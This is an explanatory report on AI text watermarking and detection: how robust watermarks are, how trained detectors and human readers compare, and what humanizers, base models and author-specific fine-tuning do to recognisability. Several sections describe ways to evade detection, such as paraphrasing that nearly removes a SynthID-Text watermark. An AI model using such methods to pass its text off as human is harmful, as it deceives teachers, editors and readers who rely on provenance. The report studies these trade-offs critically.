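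Editing reduces the information available for detection. For marks on single tokens, *Catch-22* finds that this information shrinks quadratically with the share of edited text. This fits the fourfold increase in length needed for detection when half the scores survive. For marks on whole sentences, the loss depends on how often an edit flips the signal carried by a sentence's meaning, so rewording that keeps the meaning does less harm. No design can fully combine resistance to editing, invisibility to outsiders and reliable detection. *Catch-22* therefore proposes choosing the kind of watermark based on how much editing the operator expects. Tests on paraphrased text from two older 7-billion-parameter models supported its predictions.

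Because of this limit, a company that wants its watermark to survive rewriting has a reason to move away from designs that preserve the model's odds, and so to lose the guarantee that the watermark does not harm quality on average. Some watermarks may leave quality unchanged and some may be hard to remove, but evidence that a watermark has one of these properties does not show that it has the other.

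Aaronson sees more promise in "semantic" watermarks, which mark the underlying concepts instead of the individual tokens. He says they seem to work and should be much harder to remove, but have no theoretical guarantees. Li also suggests research on them, and on detectors that combine the watermark with the general statistical traits of AI writing.

### What a positive result proves

If a text scores far above the threshold, its words almost certainly passed through a model that uses that key. The result doesn't show who had the ideas, who wrote the first draft or how much of the text the model changed. According to Fan, OpenAI says its watermark cannot establish the proportions of human and AI work in a passage, who owns it or is legally responsible for it, which account produced it, or whether it is true.

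A watermark can show that Claude chose a text's words without showing who came up with the ideas. The newsletter God of Prompt reports that, according to Anthropic, a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. If a novelist writes a chapter in Portuguese and Claude translates it into English, the detector may flag the English text, and that would be correct even though the story is the novelist's. If Claude writes a chapter in English and a person translates it into Portuguese, the detector will probably find nothing, although Claude invented the plot.

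Heavy editing can cause the same two kinds of error. If a student writes an essay from her own reading and asks Claude to rewrite it in better English, Claude may recast most of the sentences. It then makes hundreds of free choices, and the essay may score as high as one Claude wrote from scratch. Another student may have Claude write the whole essay and then reword a quarter of it, usually enough to escape detection at the length OpenAI tested. A teacher who looked only at the flags would suspect the first student, who had done more of the work.

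If an OpenAI model only polishes a sentence or two, the text still gets the watermark, as Fan writes, but the proofread letter shows that the mark will usually be too faint to find. Detection depends on how many free choices the model made, which is only loosely related to how much help the writer received. One new paragraph from Claude may leave a stronger signal than corrections throughout a long report.

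A detector can also flag a document because it quotes marked text. A reviewer who reprints 300 words of Claude's prose to criticise it has published marked text without using Claude to write anything. Scoring each paragraph separately could locate the quotation, but a single paragraph is harder to test because it is shorter.

Companies could make a positive result more informative. Aaronson agreed with a commenter that a watermark could also record which model wrote the text, and thought a timestamp was an interesting idea. A timestamp could show that a passage is older than the assignment it supposedly answers. It would not show whether a person or a model came up with the argument. As Li told Fan, the detector measures only the statistical relation between the words and the key, and cannot determine which ideas in a text matter.

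## What a watermark adds to detection that works without one

A watermark can add little when a text is in English and a model wrote all of it, because the best trained detectors already catch about 97 percent of such texts and wrongly flag almost no human writing. These detectors miss more when a model has rewritten a person's draft, when the text is in another language, or when a new model writes in an unfamiliar style.

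### Tests of trained detectors

The economists Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages by each of four AI models. The passages ranged from product reviews of about 80 words to novel excerpts of nearly 1,000. Each detector scores a text from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and caught at least 97 percent of each model's output. GPTZero caught about as many AI passages but wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the human ones. An open-source program trained on the output of GPT-2 flagged 95 percent of the human passages, so one trained detector's accuracy does not predict another's.

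Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, ran a newer version of Pangram on a larger collection, and the detector flagged none of 9,687 English texts written by humans. One of the study's authors works at Pangram, but the result agrees with the independent tests. With a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent, or three in 10,000 human texts.

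People may no longer need a specialised program to detect AI-generated text. Desai and colleagues also gave the texts to Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon and simply asked it whether a person or an AI wrote each one. It matched Pangram's detection rate and wrongly flagged one human text as AI-generated.

Rewritten text is much harder to catch. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions reduce scientific abstracts to their key points and then rewrite the abstracts from those points. The detector Pangram missed 6.5 percent of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 but 79.8 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer, a downloadable model that Meta had released shortly before the test. Detection is also weaker outside English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026)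 reports that Pangram caught 71 percent of the AI texts in a non-English benchmark.

| Test | Detector | Length of texts | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | about 80–1,000 words | 0 of 1,992 | 97–99% |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | about 80–1,000 words | 0.7% of 1,992 | 97–99.8% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Originality.ai | about 80–1,000 words | 0.1% of 1,992 | 63–97% |
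| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 751 words on average | 0 of 9,687 | 97% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 3.3.2 | abstracts, about 250 words at most | 1 of 5,000 | 20–94% of rewrites |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pangram 4 | web pages, cut at 750 words | 2 of 20,100 | 71% of non-English texts |

Researchers prefer old human texts for such tests because no chatbot could have helped write them. The false-positive rate on present-day writing is less certain. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram on published abstracts. It flagged none of the 306 from 2013 to 2015, but 15 percent of the 336 from 2023 to 2025. The share flagged was 2 percent in chemistry and 27 percent in theology. Some of the later authors probably used AI, but nobody knows how many.

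### Why AI writing has a recognisable style

Pangram describes its task as identifying an author. Writing a sentence involves many conscious and unconscious choices, and a language model makes them in the same characteristic way for all its users. Preference training, which GPT-2 and GPT-3 never went through, strengthens these habits. Developers have people or programs compare a model's answers, then adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. After many rounds, the model favours certain words, sentence structures and endings even where people would vary widely.

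Models' writing habits differ by company. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 percent of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. According to its explanations, Claude's stories end quietly and refer back to their openings, while OpenAI's models hedge their claims and point out gaps in the evidence. Gemini's news articles use dramatic adjectives and give invented people common default names.

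Style is poor evidence of origin outside those three companies. The three best models in this test attributed to Claude at least 89 percent of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that Chinese companies trained models on Claude's output. A borrowed style helps a detector recognise an unfamiliar model's text as AI writing, but it could also lead someone to blame the wrong company's model. A strong match with Anthropic's key would be much better evidence that Claude itself produced the words.

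### Human readers

Some people can detect AI writing about as well as the best software. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to read articles of under 1,000 words, half of them written by AI. In the first 60 articles, four readers who never used AI for writing flagged 57 percent of the AI articles and about 52 percent of the human ones. Their results were close to chance, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who often wrote with AI flagged 93 percent of the AI articles and only 3 or 4 percent of the human ones.

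A majority vote of the five frequent users misclassified only one of 300 articles, an AI article that it labeled human. Pangram caught 98 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the human ones. The vote was more reliable than the individual readers, one of whom caught only a sixth of the unaltered articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, then a new model. The vote was also expensive, because each reader earned two dollars per article.

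Ordinary professional readers do less well. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers at an American master's programme to rate how likely essays were to be AI-written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would have rated the AI essay as the likelier to be AI-written about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPTZero flagged only 68 percent of the essays they thought were probably AI-written. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for quality. Relying on readers alone can therefore harm honest applicants whose prose sounds like a chatbot's.

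### Whether detection by style can last

Trained detectors would stop working if AI and human writing became indistinguishable. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues showed mathematically that detection is limited by the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of writing, which is the largest gap any detector could achieve between its detection rate and its false-positive rate. With a TV of 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human texts can catch at most 21 percent of AI texts.

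A common summary of a detector's accuracy is its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) states the bound as

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula follows from the definition of TV. At a false-positive rate of x, the detection rate is at most x + TV or 1, whichever is smaller. Averaging this limit over x from 0 to 1 gives the right-hand side. A TV of 0.5 allows an AUROC of at most 0.875, and a TV of 0.2 allows at most 0.68.

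*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replies that more text restores detection as long as any difference remains. If a habit appears in 55 percent of AI sentences and 45 percent of human ones, a single sentence gives a total variation distance (TV) of only 0.1. But if the sentences are independent, a detector that counts the habit over 100 sentences can catch about 38 percent of AI texts at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and about 95 percent over 400 sentences. Both results are correct, because the bound applies to a text of a given length and TV grows with length. This helps less when a teacher has only one short essay, whose sentences also depend on each other.

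So far, the bound hardly limits trained detectors on English text written entirely by a model. A detector that catches 97 percent of such texts with almost no false positives shows that the TV for that collection is at least about 0.97. If human and model styles did converge, a watermark could still work, as Sadasivan and colleagues note, because the key creates a difference that doesn't depend on style. So one reason to use a watermark is that trained detectors might fail in the future.

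### How the two kinds of detector compare

The operator of a watermark detector can choose its false-positive rate, because unmarked text matches the key only by chance. A trained detector's rate is estimated from past samples and may be wrong for kinds of writers those samples left out. Critics have worried especially about people writing in a second language, although Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants. Still, Pangram's measured false-positive rates in the large tests were 0.02 percent or less, far below the 1 percent at which researchers usually report watermark detection.

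Trained detectors have a clear advantage on short texts. Jabarian and Imas also tested passages of under 50 words, which are too short for most watermarks and well below the EU code's threshold of 200 tokens. Pangram missed few of the AI passages, except in news, but it wrongly flagged up to 2.5 percent of human passages in some genres. Short excerpts from a longer work can also be wrongly flagged. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist deBoer describes an accuser who submitted one section of an old post, which the detector rated 100 percent AI with high confidence. DeBoer says no AI wrote or edited anything he publishes.

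Both kinds of detector struggle with human writing that AI has edited. Karr and colleagues had Gemini polish human abstracts, with instructions to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which allowed far more than grammar corrections. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the older abstracts and 80 percent of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent. Pangram ignores AI editing below a certain amount, and Mowshowitz and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt consider this an advantage over a watermark. In practice the difference may be small, because a few corrections leave too faint a watermark to detect, while a thorough rewrite can trigger either kind of detector.

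An ordinary watermark cannot detect the reverse case, in which a person writes up a model's ideas, because the person chose every word. Judging the content can help here. Desai and colleagues asked models who had come up with the ideas in such texts. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered "AI" for 98 percent of them, but Gemini 4 Argon did so for only 30 percent.

Trained detectors can miss text from new models, a weakness that watermarks don't share. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors on each company's earlier models and tested them on the next one. The detectors caught at least 85 percent of rewrites from 18 of 20 new versions, but only 27 percent from GPT-5 and 4 percent from Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary had changed most. If a company watermarks its new model, its watermark detector can work from the day of release. That would not help with a downloadable model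 such as Muse-Glimmer, which people can run without a watermark. Pangram's low miss rate for GPT-5, about a year after that model came out, also suggests that a good trained detector can catch up.

Neither a watermark detector nor a trained detector gives an accused person satisfactory proof. A watermark detector can report how unlikely a match would be by chance, but the accused can't check the calculation without the key. Gruber, in Daring Fireball, objects to a test that depends on a company's secret. A trained detector's score is harder to interpret. After a critic accused the winner of a literary prize of using AI, Emily (2026) considered in *Pangram is not an oracle* what a tool's overall accuracy can show about a single text. A low error rate on thousands of texts doesn't show whether the tool is wrong about this one.

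A general-purpose model can at least quote the phrases that led it to flag a text, so the writer can respond to them. But its reasons may be persuasive and wrong. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 sometimes classified a text as human-written because it mentioned a date before modern chatbots existed. When the model used this argument on AI-written texts based on human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80 to 35 percent.

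Watermarks also make readers depend on every company whose models might have written a text. Aaronson reports that Google restricted access to its detector so heavily that it was of limited use to colleagues trying to catch cheating students. He now mostly sends those colleagues to Pangram. Srinivasan points out in *Detecting AI fingerprints* (2024) that a checker may have to try one company's detector after another and still not know whether the right one was among them. Using several detectors also produces more false positives. Ten independent watermark detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1 percent, would together flag nearly 10 percent of human texts.

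One trained detector can cover many companies' models, but it makes people dependent on whoever sells it. On 30 September 2026, Pangram withdrew the version that Nakajima and Mizuno had tested, so anyone whose text that version had flagged could no longer repeat the test.

### How many texts a watermark adds

The added identifiability depends on the overlap between the two detectors, as an experience with two trained detectors illustrates. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes running Pangram and GPTZero on the same 1,000 articles. Both flagged 392, Pangram alone flagged 108, and GPTZero alone flagged 10. An editor who already used GPTZero would have gained 108 flags by adding Pangram, while one who already used Pangram would have gained only 10 from GPTZero. (The 1,000 articles were half ones that Pangram had labelled AI and half ones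 it had labelled human, and nobody knew the true authors.)

Suppose there are 1,000 AI texts and a watermark detector catches 80 percent of those that carry the mark, roughly OpenAI's result at 200 tokens. The table shows how many more texts it would catch than a trained detector alone when the trained detector catches 970, as with wholly AI-written English, and when it catches 660, about Pangram's average for rewritten abstracts.

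| Caught by the trained detector | Share carrying the mark | Added if the overlap is as large as possible | Added if the detectors miss texts independently | Added if the overlap is as small as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 970 | All | 0 | 24 | 30 |
| 970 | Half | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| 660 | All | 140 | 272 | 340 |
| 660 | Half | 0 | 136 | 340 |

A watermark can add at most the texts that the trained detector misses, so in the first two rows even a perfect watermark could add only 30. For short passages and reworded texts, the two detectors probably overlap more than they would if they were independent, because these texts are difficult for both. They may overlap less for text from a company's newest model or for AI text in languages that the trained detector handles poorly.

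A watermark detector can also add wrong flags. Suppose the 1,000 AI texts are mixed with 10,000 human ones, and the trained detector wrongly flags two of the human texts. In the first row, a watermark detector with a false-positive rate of 1 percent would add about 24 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so using it this way would be a mistake. At a rate of 0.01 percent, it would add only one wrong flag, but the stricter threshold would also reduce the number of added correct flags below 24.

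A better use of a second detector may be to confirm the first one's flags. A trained detector's mistakes depend on style, while a watermark detector's depend on chance matches with a key, so they should be nearly independent. If a university accused students only when both detectors flagged an essay, and the detectors' false-positive rates were 0.02 and 1 percent, it would accuse about two honest students in a million. Requiring both flags wouldn't identify any more AI-generated texts, but it would make accusations much more reliable. The university could no longer act on essays from unmarked models, however.

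### Who would be caught

In *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, Goedecke argues that watermarks will catch nobody new, because careful readers already recognise most AI prose. Some users avoid the usual AI style, but a reader suspicious enough to try Anthropic's detector could already have used Pangram, which doesn't need a watermark. Gruber reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that anyone for whom being caught matters, such as a student, will choose a model without a watermark or run the text through a paraphrasing tool.

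Mowshowitz replies that people rarely go to this trouble. Anyone can already rewrite a text until Pangram classifies it as human, but in his experience almost nobody does. He therefore expects a little extra work to deter most people, and says those who do remove a watermark will have shown that they knew they were cheating. Srinivasan had also described the realistic aim as making evasion harder, but expected watermarks to be of limited use where the stakes are high.

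Behavioural evidence supports Mowshowitz's view that many people don't hide their use of AI, even when they have a lot to lose. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied made applicants sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. In 2025, 56 percent of them nonetheless submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified, with high confidence, as mainly AI-written. GPTZero had flagged virtually no essays from before ChatGPT. AI researchers can be just as careless. Nakajima and Mizuno report that one track of the NeurIPS conference screened its 2026 submissions with Pangram and rejected 178 of them, or 18 percent, without review.

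These figures don't measure what share of AI users hide successfully, because anyone who fooled the detector counts as honest. The programme also didn't screen essays with a detector, so applicants may have thought they were unlikely to be caught. Avoiding a watermark can also be easier than fooling Pangram, since it may only require switching apps, while fooling Pangram means rewriting each text. As more large companies add watermarks, finding an app without one becomes less convenient, but people can still use downloadable models.

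Mowshowitz's reply is a good answer to Gruber, but it also strengthens Goedecke's case. A watermark most easily catches people who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged, and trained detectors already catch nearly all of them. The additional people caught would mostly be those who had a watermarked model rewrite their own draft and then left its wording alone. Catching them would help a journal that requires authors to disclose AI rewriting, but it might not help a teacher who cares only about whose ideas an essay contains.

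Goedecke's argument assumes that a suspicious reader has access to a good trained detector and is willing to pay for it. Desai and colleagues report that, at standard prices, checking 1,000 documents of average length costs $376 with Pangram and $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A prize jury could afford that, but it would be expensive for a website with millions of posts. Goedecke notes that testing for a watermark takes less computing than running a language model. If companies offered cheap bulk access to their watermark detectors, a watermark could reveal AI text that Pangram would catch but nobody would pay to check.

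## What it costs to make AI text harder to recognise

People who want AI text to pass as human try to change the style that gives it away. How much this lowers quality depends on the method. Models without preference training write text that is far harder to recognise, but they are much less useful. Tools that reword finished text often distort its facts and don't reliably hide that AI wrote it. But in one experiment, training models on a single author's books made their writing both harder to recognise and better liked, so making AI text harder to recognise doesn't have to make it worse.

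### Models before preference training

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a base model, which learns only to continue text. Then, in post-training, they teach the model to follow instructions, usually by showing it good answers, before putting it through preference training.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave the base and post-trained versions of several open models the opening of a human text, such as a news article or a college essay, and compared continuations of similar length. The AI detector Pangram flagged 98.5 percent of the continuations by post-trained models but only 9.2 percent of those by base models. For GPTZero, another detector, the rates were 84.5 and 2.9 percent. The researchers had filtered out base-model continuations that broke down, so garbled text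 doesn't explain the low rates. Part of the gap comes from the format of the prompts, since each version got its usual kind. With identical prompts, the detection rates of three post-trained models were still 31 to 90 percentage points higher than those of their base versions.

However, the base models wrote worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the post-trained version for fluency in 94 percent of comparisons and for relevance in 97 percent. In a small check, human judges also tended to prefer the post-trained version.

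*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025) examined the steps of post-training separately, using Meta's early model Llama-7B. A GPT-4-based judge compared answers to 805 instructions from each version of the model with those of a much stronger model. The detectors were GPTZero and Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The table gives each detector's AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

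| Version of Llama-7B | Answers preferred to the stronger model's | Fast-DetectGPT | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.1% | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| After training on example answers | 9.4% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| After preference training as well | 20.6% | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Usefulness and recognisability rose together at each step, but the answers also got longer, and both detectors generally do better on longer texts. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model answered in one short sentence and the final version in a paragraph. The pattern also did not hold on a second task, answering questions from the StackExchange forums, where Fast-DetectGPT's score fell from 0.91 for the base model to 0.84 for the final version and GPTZero's barely changed.

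Other comparisons find that base models write more like people. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style in English. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared news articles by older base models and newer instruction-trained ones. The newer models used a narrower range of grammar and especially of vocabulary, while human news writing had stayed the same. The newer models differ in more than their post-training, so this comparison alone can't show what narrowed their style.

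A developer may be able to remove the recognisable style of AI text without losing all the benefits of post-training. Anand and colleagues suppressed some of the internal changes that post-training had made in 11 models, and Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 points for seven of them. In the quality test, Claude still preferred the altered models' text to the base models' for relevance in 95 percent of comparisons, but for fluency in only 66 percent. This suggests that the ability to stay on topic is largely separable from the recognisable style, and that fluency is less so. The loss of quality may be larger than these averages suggest, because the detection rate had fallen by only about 6 points for two of the five models in the quality test. Stronger suppression lowered detection further but made the text less fluent and less relevant.

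### Reworded text

Companies sell programs called humanizers, which reword AI text so that detectors will classify it as human. Pangram employees examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing programs in Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), *DAMAGE*. They sorted the programs into three groups by quality and asked GPT-4o whether each original or its reworded version was more fluent. It chose the reworded version 26 percent of the time for the best group, 15 percent for the middle group and 3 percent for the worst. Some programs inserted invented citations, rows of question marks or meaningless strings of letters.

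GPT-4o may rate prose more highly if it resembles its own, and Pangram sells a product that competes with these programs. Still, invented citations are a fault by any standard. The rewording also only partly prevented detection, since GPTZero's detection rate on academic texts fell from 99.7 to about 60 percent at a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

Damage to facts is easier to measure than damage to style. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) used a program to check whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived in the output of 11 commercial humanizers. Of the 33 AI-written source texts, 20 contained such details. Each humanizer changed or dropped at least one detail in 35 to 65 percent of those 20 texts.

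Most of these changes were to words in quotation marks, many of them sample phrases or rhetorical questions, which a writer can reword without saying anything false. The most careful humanizer changed a number or name in 11 percent of texts, and the other ten did so in 21 to 58 percent. The checking program wrongly flagged some harmless changes, but it also missed one text in which advice to rest for two or three days before an event became advice to take it easy the day before.

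Among 11 humanizers, Wang and colleagues found a weak tendency for those that fooled detectors better to do more damage to the text. With so few products, this could be due to chance, so it is little evidence that hiding a text's origin requires damaging it. The two humanizers that fooled detectors least still altered details in 45 and 55 percent of the texts. A user may therefore accept altered facts and get little concealment in return.

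How well a humanizer hides AI text also depends on who or what checks it. Seven commercial detectors gave texts from the most evasive humanizer an average 96 percent probability of human authorship. Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between stated options, gave the same texts an 86 percent probability of AI authorship, compared with an average of 93 percent for the unaltered sources. However, Jev produces too many false positives to serve as a detector on its own, since it classified 24 percent of human passages in another test as AI-written. Human readers can also be hard to fool. The five frequent ChatGPT users in Russell and colleagues' study misjudged only one article in a set of 300 that included paraphrased and humanized texts.

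Rewording a text repeatedly can damage it further while making it only slightly harder to detect. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes a test in which a small Mistral model reworded machine-written texts three times. A trained detector still caught 95 percent of them, but only 13 percent of the events in the originals remained. The verbs, already more varied than in human writing, became even more varied. A better model would probably preserve more of the content, so these figures illustrate a bad case rather than a typical one.

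### Models trained on one author's books

The best evidence that the trade-off is avoidable comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. They gave three chatbots the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author. They also trained a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

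The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and higher values favour the AI text. A ratio of 1.87 means readers chose the AI excerpt about 58 percent of the time.

| | Chatbots with instructions and samples | GPT-4o trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
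| Quality, judged by trained writers | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| Quality, judged by general readers | 1.82 | 5.42 |
| Likeness to the author, judged by trained writers | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Likeness to the author, judged by general readers | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| Share flagged by Pangram | 97% | 3% |

The trained writers went from strongly preferring human work to somewhat preferring the AI's, while Pangram's detection rate fell sharply. Clichés help explain why the two changed together. With the ordinary chatbots, the trained writers were less likely to choose an excerpt if Pangram rated it as more likely to be AI-written, and clichés accounted for about 16 percent of that link. After the training on an author's books, they accounted for almost none of it. Removing clichés can therefore make a text both better and harder to recognise.

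General readers already preferred the ordinary chatbots' prose to the human writers', even though Pangram recognised nearly all of it as AI-generated. They did not see the recognisable style as a defect. Whether making text less recognisable improves it therefore depends partly on which readers are judging it.

The 3 percent comes from only 30 excerpts, one per author. Pangram caught one of them, so the true rate could be as high as 17 percent. The ordinary excerpts came from three chatbots and covered 50 authors, so the training isn't the only difference between the two columns. The ratings cover only short literary passages, so they don't show whether a model trained this way still answers questions or writes code as well as before. A loss of ability there would also be a drawback of the training.

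Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report a similar reversal. Expert judges preferred the human text in 82.7 percent of cases before the training and preferred the AI text in 62 percent after it. But the study used the same 28 writers, so it is not independent confirmation.

Training a model on social media posts also made its text harder to recognise. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), people correctly sorted human and AI tweets 61 percent of the time when an ordinary model had written the AI ones, but only 54 percent of the time, close to guessing, when the model had been trained on real posts. People expected AI tweets to be formal, grammatical and full of hashtags, and these expectations misled them after the training. The accuracy of classifiers fell by up to almost 30 percentage points.

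Longer works may be harder to disguise, because a model's habits also show in its plots. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI stories that were based on the same premises and averaged nearly 5,000 words. Its classifier used only choices about plot, character and time, not style. It scored 93 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed AI stories and wrongly flagged human ones, and did about as well on AI stories whose style had been edited. The AI stories tended to explain their themes too openly and to follow a single tidy plot. But ordinary chatbots wrote the AI stories, and a model trained on one novelist's books might learn that novelist's way of plotting as well.

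### Removing tics and concealing origin

Companies also change their models' style for readers' sake. OpenAI promised "fewer emojis" in an update to GPT-4o, as quoted in Willison's *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* (2025). It cut stock phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." from GPT-5.3 Instant, according to 9to5Mac. A further update reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…", according to TechRadar's *Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity*. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) described GPT-5.5 Instant as easier to read and more natural in everyday conversation, with fewer answers full of bullet points.

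In these announcements, OpenAI presented the changes as improvements in tone and readability, not as ways to avoid detection. The changes don't seem to have prevented detection either, since Pangram still caught 97 percent of AI texts in the tests by Desai and colleagues later in 2026.

The em dash is a less clear case. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would stop using em dashes if a user's standing instructions told it to. The default did not change, according to heise online's report *Sam Altman*. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* notes that many people saw the dash as a sign of AI writing. A setting that helps users who dislike the dashes can therefore also help a student hide that AI wrote an essay.

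A company's other choices indicate its purpose better than any one change of style. If it removes tics but keeps a watermark or supports disclosure, its text can become more pleasant to read and still be identifiable. OpenAI announced its watermark a few months after the last of these updates. A humanizer company sells a way to evade detection, which can include watermark detection. In one test by Masrour and colleagues, paraphrasing cut the detection rate for SynthID-Text from 66.5 to 1.5 percent.

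### The case for less recognisable text

People who use AI only for help with language have the most sympathetic reason to want less recognisable text, because a reader who spots AI wording may condemn them along with people who had AI write everything. In Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency*, a philosopher contrasts a student who submits a chatbot's essay unchanged with a researcher who asks Claude to put hard-won ideas into fluent English.

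Even light editing by a language model can make a person's writing look machine-made. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models asked to make minimal edits to a person's draft increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent and reduced pronouns by 31 to 56 percent. People revising an essay typically changed the use of any word class by less than 5 percent.

The best reply is that the researcher could state in a sentence that AI had helped with her English, and still keep the credit for her ideas. But this works only if readers don't treat the statement as an admission of wrongdoing, and the Monash philosopher fears that many would treat a watermark that way. Until that changes, the researcher has a real grievance. An editing tool that kept more of her own wording would address it better than one that disguised the changes.

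Privacy is a second reason. Someone who relies on AI because of dyslexia may not want every reader of a letter to be able to tell that they used it. A commenter under Aaronson's post also predicts that companies will eventually put user IDs into their watermarks, which would expose far more than the use of AI. The reply is that writers have a right to say nothing about their tools, but not to lie to an examiner or editor who has good reason to ask. Rules could also limit a watermark to naming the model, which would keep out user IDs while leaving AI text recognisable.

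The least controversial reason to make AI text harder to recognise is to make it more pleasant to read. Nobody has a duty to keep writing clichés to help detectors. But wanting better prose justifies only a change in style, not a company dropping its watermark or a user denying that they used AI.

### The case against

The main objection to concealment is that it deceives people who care who wrote a text. Masrour and colleagues found that companies market humanizers mainly to students, who defeat the purpose of an assignment when they pass off a chatbot's work as their own. Concealment can also mislead book buyers. Russell and colleagues' *StoryScope* recounts that the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 after a detector rated it about 78 percent AI-generated.

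Another commenter under Aaronson's post replies that people should judge results, not the tools used to produce them, except in sport and in training students. The blind tests seem to support this, since readers often liked the AI text better. But Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that their study can't show whether readers would still prefer it if they knew AI had written it. A publisher would lose little by disclosing AI use if the preference held, but if it didn't, a publisher who hid AI use would be selling readers something they would have turned down.

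Spam is a more practical concern. Some humanizers are aimed at marketers who generate hundreds of blog posts and want search engines to rank them. An easily checked sign of origin would help search engines, because judging whether millions of pages are useful is harder than checking where they came from. In principle, though, search engines should judge usefulness directly, since the problem with these posts is that they are empty, whoever wrote them.

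When people can't recognise AI text, they can also lose trust in human writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon told 21 of the expert writers that they had preferred AI excerpts, then interviewed them. Many no longer felt able to distinguish good AI writing from human writing, and they wanted publishers and online platforms to require disclosure.

Defenders of concealment can argue that detection also damages trust, because it encourages people to accuse each other on statistical evidence. The commenter who wants people to judge only results compares this to chess, where statistical suspicions of cheating have led to harassment. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence before accusing anyone. But more concealment would make the problem worse, because honest writers have a harder time proving that a text is their own when AI text easily passes as human.

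## How much public text AI already writes

By August 2026, about a quarter of pages on the open web contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was probably higher among newly published pages. Nearly all of this text is unmarked because the models used did not watermark their output at the time. This greatly limits how useful watermarks are for sorting old text, but matters much less for judging new text.

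### Three ways to count

One method looks for changes in vocabulary across a large body of text. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) searched biomedical abstracts for words that had become more common than earlier years would predict. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) extended the method to the full text of 1.2 million papers, using 379 words that AI uses unusually often. If the trend from 2018 to 2022 had continued, one of those words, "these", would have appeared in 33 percent of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50 percent.

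AI must therefore have affected at least 17 percent of the abstracts, and probably more. Some abstracts that AI edited would have contained "these" anyway, so they don't add to the excess. If h is the expected share and q the observed one, the share of abstracts that AI affected is at least

(q − h) / (1 − h)

which here is 0.17/0.67, or 25 percent. This is still a minimum, because AI doesn't put "these" into every abstract it edits. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted documents containing at least one word from a larger set, and chose the set that gave the highest minimum without too much statistical noise. In simulated data, the result was within two percentage points of the true share.

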